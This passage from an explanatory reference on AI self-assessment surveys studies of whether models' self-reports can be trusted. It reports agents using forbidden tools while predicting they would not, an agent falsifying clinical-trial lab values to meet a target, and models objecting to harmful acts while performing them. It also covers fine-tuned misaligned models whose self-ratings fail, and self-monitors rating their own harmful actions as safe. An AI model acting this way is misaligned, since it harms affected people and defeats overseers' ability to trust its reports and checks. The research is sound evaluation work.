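| Knowledge test (high is good) | −8 | −15 | +7 |

The differences in the last column can't be used to correct the self-reports. For giving wrong answers to earn points, models' estimates for themselves were 32 points lower than their estimates for other agents. This was because they greatly overestimated how often other agents do this. Their self-reports were nearly right on average, so raising them by 32 points would have made them far worse. On PropensityBench, the difference was only 6 points, but the self-reports were 42 points too low. The comparison shows that models lean in their own favour, but how this affects accuracy depends on their other errors, which an evaluator can find only by measuring behaviour.

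The lean may also not be optimism in the usual sense, because a model asked "would you" often states a policy, such as "I would not", whereas it estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. Similarly, an employee asked how often they would steal from the till will probably answer with a promise rather than a forecast. In a follow-up with the smaller models, 72% of the answers about the self were exactly 0, compared with 49% for otherwise identical questions about a typical assistant.

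A model's predictions about itself also depend on how bad the behaviour sounds. When Blandfort and Pawar explained that the measured behaviour was picking a wrong answer for points, one Gemini model's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to 0%. An evaluator who measured a model's optimism only on questions about elections or patches would probably miss this bias, because answering them doesn't require the model to admit to anything.

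### A worked case

In PropensityBench, an agent can complete a task with either a safe tool or a forbidden one that works equally well. Pressure to use the forbidden tool increases as the task goes on. Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions for ten such tasks.

Every model said it would never, or almost never, use the forbidden tool. These answers of about 0% were 42 points too low, which implies that the models used it about 42% of the time. They estimated that AI agents in general would use it about 7% of the time. After seeing the test items, they raised their estimates to about 13% for themselves and 23% for agents in general. Asking about agents in general instead of the models themselves therefore removed only a small part of the error.

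If an evaluator instead adds the full 42 points to each self-report, the average is right, but the estimate is 42% for every model on every task, so the evaluator still can't tell which tasks are dangerous or which models to keep away from them.

The correction works even worse for the safest models. The 42-point figure covers only nine of the 12 entries, because the researchers left out the three that never used the forbidden tool in any of the ten tasks: GPT-5.5 in both settings, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. For those three, an answer of 0% matched their behaviour exactly, and the correction would make it 42 points too high. Including them would reduce the average bias to about −32 points, but no single number could correct both groups, because a model that never misuses the tool gives the same answer as one that often does.

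When the models could see the test items, their answers about AI agents in general had a correlation of +0.43 with their own behaviour across tasks, compared with +0.06 for their answers about themselves. The models apparently had some information about which tasks were risky, but didn't apply it to themselves.

Across all nine evaluations, the gain was smaller. Asking the model directly about AI agents in general instead of about itself reduced the average bias from −19 to −7 points, because the errors were spread more evenly above and below the truth. But the average size of the error rose slightly, from 25 to 27 points. The change would therefore help someone estimating the total number of incidents across many situations, but not someone deciding whether to let one model take one action.

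The other models' measured behaviour was a better predictor, with an average error of 18 points and almost no bias. Blandfort and Pawar recommend using it where direct measurement is impossible. However, an evaluator who can test other models in a situation can usually test this one in it too.

### Models trained to misbehave

These results seem to conflict with evidence that models can report harmful changes in themselves. That evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it harmful in many unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment.

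In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then fine-tuned them again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves, without showing them examples of what they had done.

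On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after training on wrong trivia, and their ratings of their own harmfulness rose from near zero to 0.62. Across 15 models, harmfulness and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79.

This is compatible with a correlation of +0.04, because the two studies measured different things. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model can predict in which situations it will misbehave. Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether the self-ratings of models from one family differ before and after training that changes them drastically. A model might well report that it has become much worse and still be unable to predict when it will cause harm. Vaugrante and colleagues point out that such a model may have learned to describe itself as bad without examining itself.

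The self-ratings also improved sooner than the models' behavior. After the second round of training on trivia, the ratings fell most of the way back, to 0.14, while harmfulness fell less than halfway back, to 0.43. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models. The scoring method may have widened it, because the researchers kept only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, so a model that had mostly recovered could still score badly. They also used GPT-4.1 itself as the judge.

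Self-report can fail completely after other kinds of training. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material. They asked each version whether a description of a clearly aligned AI or one of a clearly misaligned AI fitted it better. They also counted how many of 350 prompts drew a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts, again using an AI judge.

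| Training material | Harmful on at least one of ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

An evaluator who had checked self-reports only on the models with bad financial, sports or medical advice would have trusted such reports, and then wrongly passed the legal and security models as safe. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its harmful answers beside an alternative, it chose its own answer as more typical of itself only 14% of the time, compared with 97% when its answer was harmless.

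When Weckauff and colleagues used a set of questions that included graded scales, the same three models rated themselves at 0.28 to 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original model. These scores partly revealed a change that did not show when the models chose between two descriptions. An evaluator who has the original model for comparison could therefore treat a rise in the score as a warning, but the absence of a rise would prove little.

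Weckauff and colleagues also asked models to predict the harm score that a judge would give their next answer. All the models guessed too low for answers that turned out harmful and too high for harmless ones. The researchers point out that anyone with only a vague idea of the outcome would produce the same pattern once the answers were sorted by their actual scores, so it doesn't necessarily mean the models are biased towards moderate scores.

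### Judging misconduct after the fact

A model may misbehave even though it can identify the behaviour as wrong. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models tasks in which working honestly would mean missing a target. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a laboratory value just above the limit. MiniMax-M2.7 treated those 25 values as probable typing errors and overwrote them with lower ones.

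Rates of misconduct ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The researchers later asked each model to judge the record of its own runs. Depending on the model, it condemned between 61% and 96% of the runs that a panel of AI judges had classed as misconduct, so ignorance of the rules explains only a minority of the cases.

However, the models condemned the conduct after seeing the whole record, and nobody had asked them beforehand whether they would falsify data, so their judgments aren't forecasts. The percentages also don't measure how many innocent runs a model would condemn.

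Three of the four models on the panel were slightly more lenient with their own runs than the other judges were. GPT-5.5 found misconduct in 18.8% of its runs, while the others found it in 21.2%. The gap was 3.8 points for Grok 4.20 and 5.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 had no misconduct in its runs to be lenient about. A judge that was lenient with every model would show the same gap, so the researchers also compared the judges on other models' runs. On those runs, GPT-5.5 and Grok were stricter than their peers by 4.0 and 3.6 points, while Gemini was 1.5 points more lenient.

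With about 80 runs per model, these gaps amount to only two, three and four runs, and the researchers don't treat them as statistically tested. They also didn't tell the judges which model's runs they were reading. A model with lax standards on some point would both commit an offence and excuse it, even if it didn't favour itself. No human checked the judges' scores, so the judges' mistakes could also explain gaps this small.

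### Refusals that accompany the act

A refusal is also a claim about conduct, and the model's actions can contradict it immediately. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models 21 ordinary office tools and workplace requests that were clearly wrong, such as setting a hiring filter to show only men. In 8.57% of the cases where a model made a substantive tool call, a judging model found a refusal or an ethical objection alongside a harmful action. Qwen3-14B, for instance, tried to pay a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal. When the researchers replayed the contradictory calls in a simulated company, 69% of them changed something.

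The figure of 8.57% is a share of the 16,822 trials with a substantive call, not a share of all refusals. It comes to about 1,440 of more than 194,000 trials. In most of the other trials the model made no substantive call, presumably often because it refused. Stated refusals were therefore probably false much less often than 8.57% of the time, though not for every model. Half of Llama-4-Scout's substantive calls came with a refusal or objection, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no substantive calls.

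The true frequency is uncertain because the judge often confused this category with plain compliance. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and disagreed with a third of the contradictions the judge had found. Adjusting for the judge's errors raises the estimate to 12.9%, with a confidence interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. This adjustment assumes that the judge makes the same errors in the other four languages.

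### Agents' ratings of their own actions

Companies could ask an agent to rate the risk of each action and block those with high ratings. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested such ratings in ten models. In one version, the model rated an action shown in the user's message in a fresh conversation. In the others, the action appeared as the model's own, either in the same reply as the rating or in the model's previous turn.

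Models generally rated actions as safer and more correct when the actions appeared as their own. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve its own patch when that patch implemented malicious instructions planted in the code as it was to approve the same patch presented neutrally. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the effect.

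This fits the quiz experiment in the previous section, where models were more confident in answers that appeared in their own turn. Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference, usually less than half a point out of 10. The effect depended on the patch appearing in the model's own turn, and was usually strongest when the model had actually written it.

The ratings rose more for bad patches than for good ones, so subtracting a constant can't correct them. In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the next turn and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. Having the model rate the patch in a new conversation avoids most of the problem.

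The 0.99 is surprisingly high, since the reviewing agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study also saw finished patches in a fresh context and scored only 0.51 to 0.58. The tasks were different. Khullar and colleagues took theirs from SWE-bench, an older collection whose solutions are public, so the models may have seen some of those solutions in training. Whatever the reason, the choice of tasks affected the scores much more than who appeared to be the author.

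When Khullar and colleagues had a model rate patches written by another model, its ratings stayed accurate even in the format that makes a patch look like the rater's own. A developer who tested an agent only on a fixed set of other models' actions would therefore overestimate how well it judges its own. The checkable questions need to include some about actions the agent has just taken. The study used short, simple tasks, so the effect could be larger or smaller in long runs.

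There is less evidence about actions that an agent is still planning. *AURA-Eval* (2026) stops recorded runs at a dangerous decision and asks a model to write the next thought and action. A panel of AI judges then decides from the reasoning whether the model noticed the risk, and from the action whether it proceeded safely. When the researchers removed the review before the action, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. So a rate of safe conduct measured with this review may not hold without it.

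However, neither *AURA-Eval* nor the study by Khullar and colleagues compares an agent's stated probability that its planned action will cause harm with how often harm follows. A risk rating of 3 out of 10 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, so nobody can measure how much it understates the risk. An evaluator could make this comparison in a sandbox by recording the agent's stated probability before each action, letting the action proceed and checking for damage, although rare harms would require thousands of runs.

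## Does a bias measured in one domain appear in another?

An evaluator who can't let an agent cause real damage has to measure its bias on safer questions and assume that the result carries over. Suppose a model overestimates its success on history questions by 20 percentage points, and the evaluator wants to know its bias on chemistry questions. The sign of the bias carries over if the model also overestimates its success in chemistry, and the size carries over if it does so by about 20 points. A correction fitted to the history questions carries over if it also converts the model's stated probabilities into accurate ones in chemistry.

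The same correction can work in two subjects even when the model's average bias differs between them. Suppose that in both history and chemistry, 70% of the model's answers are right when it states 90% confidence, and 60% are right when it states 60%. If it states 90% for every history question and 60% for every chemistry question, its bias is +20 points in history and zero in chemistry. Lowering 90% to 70% and leaving 60% unchanged corrects its stated confidence in both subjects.

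Most studies of transfer report the expected calibration error (ECE) with and without a correction, so they test only whether the correction carries over. Readers can work out the sign and size of a bias only when a study also reports average confidence and success rates.

### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Their 11 models, from 2024 and 2025, were overconfident by 9 points on average across six sets of questions, but the direction of the bias varied between sets. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance test, where they averaged 58.6% correct, and when they judged supplied answers, about half of which were false. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well, every model except the smallest was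 underconfident.

The same reversal appeared within a single subject. In LifeEval, the test about a person's age at death, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average that their guess was within one year of the truth. The actual probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points.

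From the hardest questions to the easiest, the probability of success rose by 82 points and stated confidence by only 46. A straight line through those two averages gives

stated confidence ≈ 29 + 0.56 × success rate,

with both in percent. The bias on this line is zero at a success rate of about 66%. It is about +14 points on tasks that the models get right 35% of the time, and −11 on tasks that they get right 90% of the time. A correction learned on the easy tasks would therefore make the estimates on the hard ones worse.

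Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation for the effect. Suppose a model gets 65% of all questions right but can judge only roughly how hard each one is. It does best by keeping its estimates fairly close to 65%. These estimates can be perfectly calibrated over the full set and still be too high for the hard questions and too low for the easy ones. This bias comes from selecting questions by difficulty, so it can appear even if the model has no preference for good news.

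Michael and colleagues accept that this explains part of the overconfidence they measured, because some of their question sets were hard. They suggest that overconfidence also arises because a model can't allow for relevant facts it has no information about.

The hard-easy effect was much weaker in some models than in others. The researchers measured how fast overconfidence on LifeEval rose with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence fully follows difficulty and 1 means it doesn't respond at all. The six chat models averaged 0.73, and Claude Haiku 3 scored 1.00. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17, and their mean confidence of 53.5% almost matched their score of 54.2%. So the effect may matter less for stronger models. But difficulty is unusually easy to see in LifeEval, because each question specifies how close the guess has to be, while a request to fix a login service gives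 no indication of how hard the fix will be.

### Sign and size across subjects

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy and average confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on five mathematics tests and five sets of factual questions. The biases in the last column are calculated from these figures and are approximate because some answers lacked a usable confidence figure.

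| Test | Subject | Correct | Stated confidence | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | mathematics | 79.8% | 99.5% | +20 |
| AMC 2023 | mathematics | 69.8% | 99.1% | +29 |
| WebQuestions | facts | 53.9% | 98.3% | +44 |
| AMC 2024 | mathematics | 43.3% | 98.0% | +55 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | facts | 33.2% | 94.7% | +62 |
| SQuAD | facts | 30.7% | 92.3% | +62 |
| AIME 2024 | mathematics | 25.0% | 97.2% | +72 |
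| PopQA | facts | 22.1% | 95.3% | +73 |
| AIME 2025 | mathematics | 18.7% | 97.7% | +79 |
| MuSiQue | facts | 16.1% | 84.9% | +69 |

The bias had the same sign on all ten tests. This is only weak evidence that a bias in one domain appears in another, because a model that states about 95% confidence for nearly every answer will be overconfident on any test where its accuracy is below that.

The size of the bias depended far more on the model's success rate than on the subject. The model had almost the same bias on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, as on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, because it got about a quarter of each right. On MATH500, which is also mathematics, the bias was only +20 points. An evaluator who subtracted those 20 points from the PopQA estimates would have left them 53 points too high.

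The same is true of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The model got about 54% right on both, and its calibration errors were nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.45. Almost all of that error was overconfidence, because the model hardly ever stated a confidence below 50%.

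Training can break this regularity. Ni and colleagues also tested a copy of Qwen3-8B that had been trained on mathematics with a reward for both correct answers and accurate confidence. Its average bias was +6 points in mathematics and +31 points on factual questions. Using the mathematics result to estimate the bias on factual questions would have given the right sign but only about a fifth of the size.

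### Corrections learned on mathematics

Several groups have trained a model to state accurate confidence in mathematics, where software can check the answers, and then tested it on factual questions. In *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), the model states two probabilities. Before reasoning, it estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this estimate with the share of several attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that this answer is right, and training compares this second estimate with whether the answer was correct. The researchers trained two models this way, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and scored the second estimate.

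Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to state one probability, and penalised its squared error. Ni and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer was right, without changing the model's own estimates.

In the table, "before" is the calibration error of the model's ordinary stated confidence, and "after" is the error with the method learned on mathematics. Wu and colleagues used a smoothed version of the ECE.

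| Study and model | Tested on | Correct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | TriviaQA (trivia) | 63% | 0.276 | 0.082 |
| | GPQA (graduate science) | 38% | 0.419 | 0.093 |
| | SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 | 0.296 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 | 0.111 |
| | GPQA | 58% | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| | SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 | 0.399 |
| Wu and colleagues, 4B | SimpleQA | 6% | 0.821 | 0.459 |
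| Ni and colleagues, 8B | five factual sets | 31% | 0.612 | 0.104 |

Every correction reduced the error, often greatly. The separate network did about as well on facts (0.104) as on mathematics (0.103). The other methods left large errors on SimpleQA, and since only about one answer in twenty was right, almost all of that error was overconfidence. The 7-billion-parameter model's average confidence fell from roughly 77% to 35%, but it should have been about 5%.

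One of the simpler methods that Finlay and colleagues tested for comparison gave the 30-billion-parameter model a low ECE of 0.023 in mathematics, even though the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The model had apparently learned to state about 83% confidence every time, which was its success rate in mathematics. On GPQA and TriviaQA, where it got 61% and 62% right, the ECE rose to 0.19 and 0.18. On SimpleQA it was 0.76. Each of these errors is close to the difference between 83% and the model's success rate on that dataset.

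An evaluator also cannot choose the best correction by seeing which works best on the checkable questions. Finlay and colleagues trained a version of the 7-billion-parameter model with the two training targets swapped, so that the estimate made before reasoning was scored against a single attempt and the later one against the average of several. This version had a slightly lower error than the original in mathematics (0.024 against 0.028) but a much higher one on SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296). Wu and colleagues had a similar result with a confidence estimate taken from the critic, a network that predicts the model's reward during training. The critic's error was lower than that of stated confidence on BeyondAIME (0.061 against 0.177) but higher on SimpleQA (0.665 against 0.459).

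A correction can even reverse the bias on some datasets. The model's stated confidence was far too high on both SQuAD, where it got 32% right, and WebQuestions, where it got 57% right. The separate network that Ni and colleagues trained gave estimates 4 points too high on SQuAD and 13 points too low on WebQuestions. It removed most of the overconfidence but left a mild hard-easy effect.

These results are only indirect evidence for premise 2, that the bias is a property of the model. Finlay's and Wu's groups retrained the model, and Ni's group replaced its stated confidence with another estimate. The success of these methods suggests that the signs of a wrong answer look similar across subjects. But an evaluator who has only a stated probability needs an unmodified model to overstate its chances of being right by similar amounts across subjects, which these results don't show.

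Ordinary training shows more clearly how the bias spreads. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded the models only for right answers in mathematics, both models became worse calibrated on all three other sets. The smaller model's calibration error on GPQA rose from 0.42 to 0.61 while it got 39% of the questions right, which means it stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer.

### What similarity between tasks predicts

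*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a method closer to the proposed one. It left the model unchanged and learned a curve that converts an existing score into a probability. The study used ten kinds of score, including stated confidence, and fitted curves on trivia (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ) and obscure subjects (PopQA). The table gives the average ECE across all ten scores for the open model Ministral-3-8B.

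| Curve fitted on | Tested on trivia | Tested on science | Tested on obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curve | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Trivia | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Science | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Obscure subjects | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

All six transfers between different sets reduced the error, by 0.14 on average. Curves transferred well between trivia and science but less well to or from PopQA. Srey and colleagues attribute this to PopQA's rare subjects, which make it less like the other two sets. This can't be the whole explanation, because the science curve worked much better on PopQA than the trivia curve did, and science questions are not obviously closer than trivia questions to questions about obscure people.

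Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tested transfer for agents that solve problems in several steps by writing and running code. They reduced each run to 48 statistics about the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, such as how these changed from step to step, and fitted a simple formula that estimates the chance of success from them. The table compares a formula fitted on another set of tasks with one fitted on the target tasks.

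| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE, borrowed | ECE, fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| | Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.304 | 0.102 |
| Academic multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| | Mathematics (MATH500) | 0.081 | 0.048 |
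| | Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0.504 | 0.031 |

Similar subject matter predicts some of these results but not others. MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam both test academic reasoning, but transfer between them failed completely. Transfer from MMLU-Pro to everyday yes-or-no questions worked better than fitting on the yes-or-no questions themselves. Zhang and colleagues think the answer format matters as much as the subject, since MMLU-Pro and the yes-or-no questions both ask for a short answer from a fixed list.

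Success rates may matter more than either. On Humanity's Last Exam, the borrowed formula separated successes from failures as well as the one fitted on the target (AUROCs of 0.645 and 0.644), but its probability estimates were off by an average of 50 points. The fitted formula's Brier score of 0.090 and small calibration error imply that the agent solved roughly one question in ten, so the borrowed formula's error must consist mostly of overestimates. The borrowed formula could still be used to choose which answers to check first, but not to estimate how many were right.

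Pooling data from many domains improved calibration more than finding one similar domain. Zhang and colleagues fitted one formula to seven pooled sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants that need planning and tools. Its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for the best formula fitted on GAIA itself, about 0.26 for formulas fitted on a single other domain, and 0.38 for the probability that the model gave to the words of its final step. However, the formula fitted on GAIA had a better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245) and was better at separating successes from failures, which makes it more useful for deciding which runs to trust.

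The clearest negative result comes from *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), where predictors of a model's success did substantially worse across domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics. Kale trained one predictor on the model's internal state after it had answered, then trained another to reproduce the first one's estimates from the internal state before answering. For factual questions, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.161 to 0.133, averaged over five open models. The predictors also worked on an unfamiliar set of questions from the same domain.

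Kale's results conflict with those of Ni and colleagues, possibly because the two predictors used different inputs. Ni and colleagues' predictor used the model's internal state over a whole answer, where signs of hesitation or confusion might be similar in any subject. Kale's used only the model's reaction to the question, which may depend more on the topic. Kale's predictor also learned from at most 1,800 examples per set, while Ni and colleagues' learned from attempts at about 40,000 problems. If the difference in inputs is the main reason for the conflict, transfer will be hardest for claims that a model makes before it acts, such as that a planned action is safe.

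All these studies are about whether a model's answer or work is right. None of them separates optimism from overconfidence or tests whether a correction carries over to a model's claims about its own conduct.

### The dispute over general overconfidence

Critics of Tim Hua's warning about overconfident AIs argued that an AI has to learn from evidence and set priorities well to be capable of great harm. An AI that was overconfident about everything would repeat the same error in many kinds of work, and could easily correct it by lowering all its estimates. It would also be a poor researcher, since it would keep pursuing projects that fail. On this view, a dangerous AI might still have bad judgement in areas with little data, rather than general overconfidence.

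Others replied that the first AIs capable of serious harm might be much worse than people at learning from each mistake, and one of them put the chance of this at about 30%. An AI could correct itself in most areas by collecting past cases, measuring its errors and fitting a correction, which is the method in this reference with the AI evaluating itself. But it would need to know the outcomes and choose to spend the effort, and a question it had never studied might suddenly become important. Hua added that companies don't always fix even simple faults, and that a model might be well calibrated on tasks that are easy to check and overconfident on the rest.

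If the critics are right, the method will stop working as models improve. An evaluator will find almost no bias on checkable questions and conclude that the target claim needs no correction. But the critics expect poor judgement where feedback is scarce, and the evaluator can't infer anything about it from finding no bias elsewhere. Some of these errors might also be optimistic and others pessimistic, and then no discount for optimism would fix them.

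If AIs are slow to learn from their mistakes, a general bias will persist, and an evaluator can at least hope to learn whether it is optimistic or pessimistic. But an AI that corrects itself only where outcomes are easy to observe would be best calibrated on the questions an evaluator can check. The measured bias would then be a minimum for the bias in the target claim, and the evaluator should discount that claim by more than the measured amount.

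There is some evidence for each side. The reasoning models' average bias on LifeEval was near zero, which suggests that overconfidence isn't universal. But the models in Barkan and colleagues' game, which are now old, still overestimated their success after eight results. The copy of Qwen3-8B that received feedback on its confidence only in mathematics had a bias of +6 points there and +31 on facts, which is a small example of what Hua feared.

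Hua also doubted that forecasting would supply enough data to train a model out of overconfidence. One reply was that, besides elections and wars, a model could predict how a patient's illness will progress, whether a company will meet its stated targets, or whether a program will fail its tests after a change. The GAIA result gives this idea some support, because a correction learned from seven kinds of question transferred better than one learned from a single domain.

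### Whether the order of models holds

The size of a bias might change between domains while the ranking of models by bias stays the same. An evaluator would then know which model's claims to discount most, but not by how much.

The results in earlier sections allow only a rough comparison by company. On OptimismBench's short scenarios, relative optimism was highest for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, slightly lower for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowest for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1. When agents reviewed finished patches, Google's model was the most overconfident of the three and Anthropic's the least. On misuse of tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning both described themselves accurately, and no leading Google model was tested.

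This disagreement is very weak evidence against a stable order. The versions differ from study to study, the scenario scores are only a few points apart, and the patch estimates also reflect yes-bias and each model's success rate. Agreement wouldn't have meant much either, because two random orderings of three models match one time in six.

Wu and colleagues make a fairer comparison by testing the same model versions in two domains. GPT-5 had the lowest calibration error on both hard mathematics (0.16) and obscure facts (0.10). Gemini 2.5 Pro came next, with 0.43 and 0.45, and the small model Qwen3-4B was last, with 0.63 and 0.82. Accuracy doesn't fully explain this order, because Gemini answered more of the factual questions correctly than GPT-5 did (54.5% against 43.8%). This suggests that calibration is partly a property of the model, though the comparison covers only three models and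 both domains use short-answer questions.

### Predicting a left-out domain

To test premise 2 directly, researchers could tabulate the signed bias of many models in many domains. They would then use cross-validation: hide one domain, predict each model's bias there from the other domains, compare the prediction with the measured bias, and repeat this for every domain. The domains should include quiz questions, programming tasks and the model's own conduct. The questions in each domain should cover both good and bad outcomes, to separate optimism from yes-bias.

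Write the bias of model *m* in domain *d* as

bias = μ + *uₘ* + *w_d* + *e*,

where μ is the overall average, *uₘ* is how much more optimistic this model is than others, *w_d* is how much the domain raises or lowers every model's bias, and *e* is whatever is peculiar to this model in this domain. The method needs *uₘ* to be large compared with *e*. It also needs *w_d* to be small, because nobody can estimate *w_d* for a domain without outcomes.

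For example, suppose one model has biases of +10 and +30 points in two domains, and another has 0 and +20. Averaging each model's biases gives predictions of +20 and +10 for a third domain. If that domain is harder and the true biases are +45 and +35, the predictions have the right sign and correctly put the first model 10 points above the second, but both are 25 points too low. An evaluator could improve the predictions with outcomes for another model in the third domain, which would reveal *w_d*.

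The prediction should also beat simpler ones. If the average bias of all the models predicts as well as the model's own record, there is no evidence that the bias is specific to that model. If the model's usual success rate predicts as well as its corrected confidence, the confidence adds no information.

Michael and colleagues have already measured signed overconfidence for 11 models on six sets of questions, which fills most of the table for quiz questions. The GAIA experiment by Zhang and colleagues holds out one domain but reports only the size of the error, not its direction. A larger version with ten models and ten domains would need about 35,000 scored answers to measure each bias to within about 5 points. Those answers would be easy to collect for trivia but hard to collect for software tasks that take an agent an hour each.

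The ten tests of Qwen3-8B are enough for a small version with one model. Predicting its bias on each test from its average bias on the other nine gives the right sign every time and misses the size by 17 points on average. Without this correction, its confidence is off by 56 points. But a prediction that ignores its confidence, and assumes it will do as well on each test as it did on average on the other nine, is off by only 20 points. For this model, asking how confident it is improves the prediction only slightly once we know how often it usually succeeds.

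## How the same inference is made with human experts

Governments and engineers have long relied on expert estimates that they could not yet check. A regulator may need the probability of a reactor accident that has never happened, and a transport ministry has to approve a railway before anyone knows what it will cost. Risk analysts test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Transport planners measure how far past estimates fell short and raise new estimates accordingly. The proposal for AI models combines these methods by testing a model on questions with known answers and using its measured optimism to correct its claims about itself.

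### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the best-known test, the classical model, in 1988. Analysts have since used it for subjects including volcanoes, public health and investment banking. Each expert answers the target questions, which nobody can settle, and some seed questions, which are checkable and come from the expert's own field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst either knows them or will learn them during the study.

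For every quantity, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An engineer who gives £25 million, £50 million and £75 million for a bridge is claiming a 5% chance that it costs less than £25 million, an even chance that it costs less than £50 million and a 5% chance that it costs more than £75 million. The three numbers cut the scale into four intervals, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Write *pᵢ* for these shares and *sᵢ* for the shares that the intervals actually catch over *N* seed questions. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, measures the mismatch as

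*r* = 2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

The statistic *r* is zero for a perfect match. If the expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent, *r* roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with three degrees of freedom for four intervals. The calibration score *C* is the probability that such an expert would get a mismatch at least as large as *r* by chance.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give a simpler version that only counts how many of ten true values fall outside the expert's 90% ranges. A well-calibrated expert would have one outside on average, and would have three or more with a probability of 7%, four or more with 1%, and five or more with 0.2%.

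An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. With a uniform background, the score for one question is

*I* = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*bᵢ*),

where *bᵢ* is the share of the whole scale that interval *i* covers. The scale runs a little beyond the lowest and highest values that any expert gave. The analyst averages *I* over the seed questions, multiplies it by *C*, and gives each expert a weight proportional to the product. An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off α gets no weight. Analysts usually choose the α that makes the combined forecast score best on the seed questions.

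Suppose two engineers estimate the costs of ten finished bridges on a scale from £0 to £100 million. For every bridge, Engineer A gives a 90% range of £25 million to £75 million, and Engineer B gives a 90% range of £35 million to £65 million.

| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| True costs below the 5th percentile | 1 | 0 |
| Between the 5th and the 50th | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50th and the 95th | 4 | 4 |
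| Above the 95th percentile | 1 | 4 |
| Mismatch *r* | 0.89 | 12.4 |
| Calibration *C* | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Information *I* | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| *C* × *I* | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| Share of the weight | 98% | 2% |

With a cut-off of 0.05, B gets no weight. B's narrower ranges hardly help, because information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. The analyst forecasts the cost of a new bridge by averaging the engineers' probability distributions with these weights.

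### Weighting without correcting

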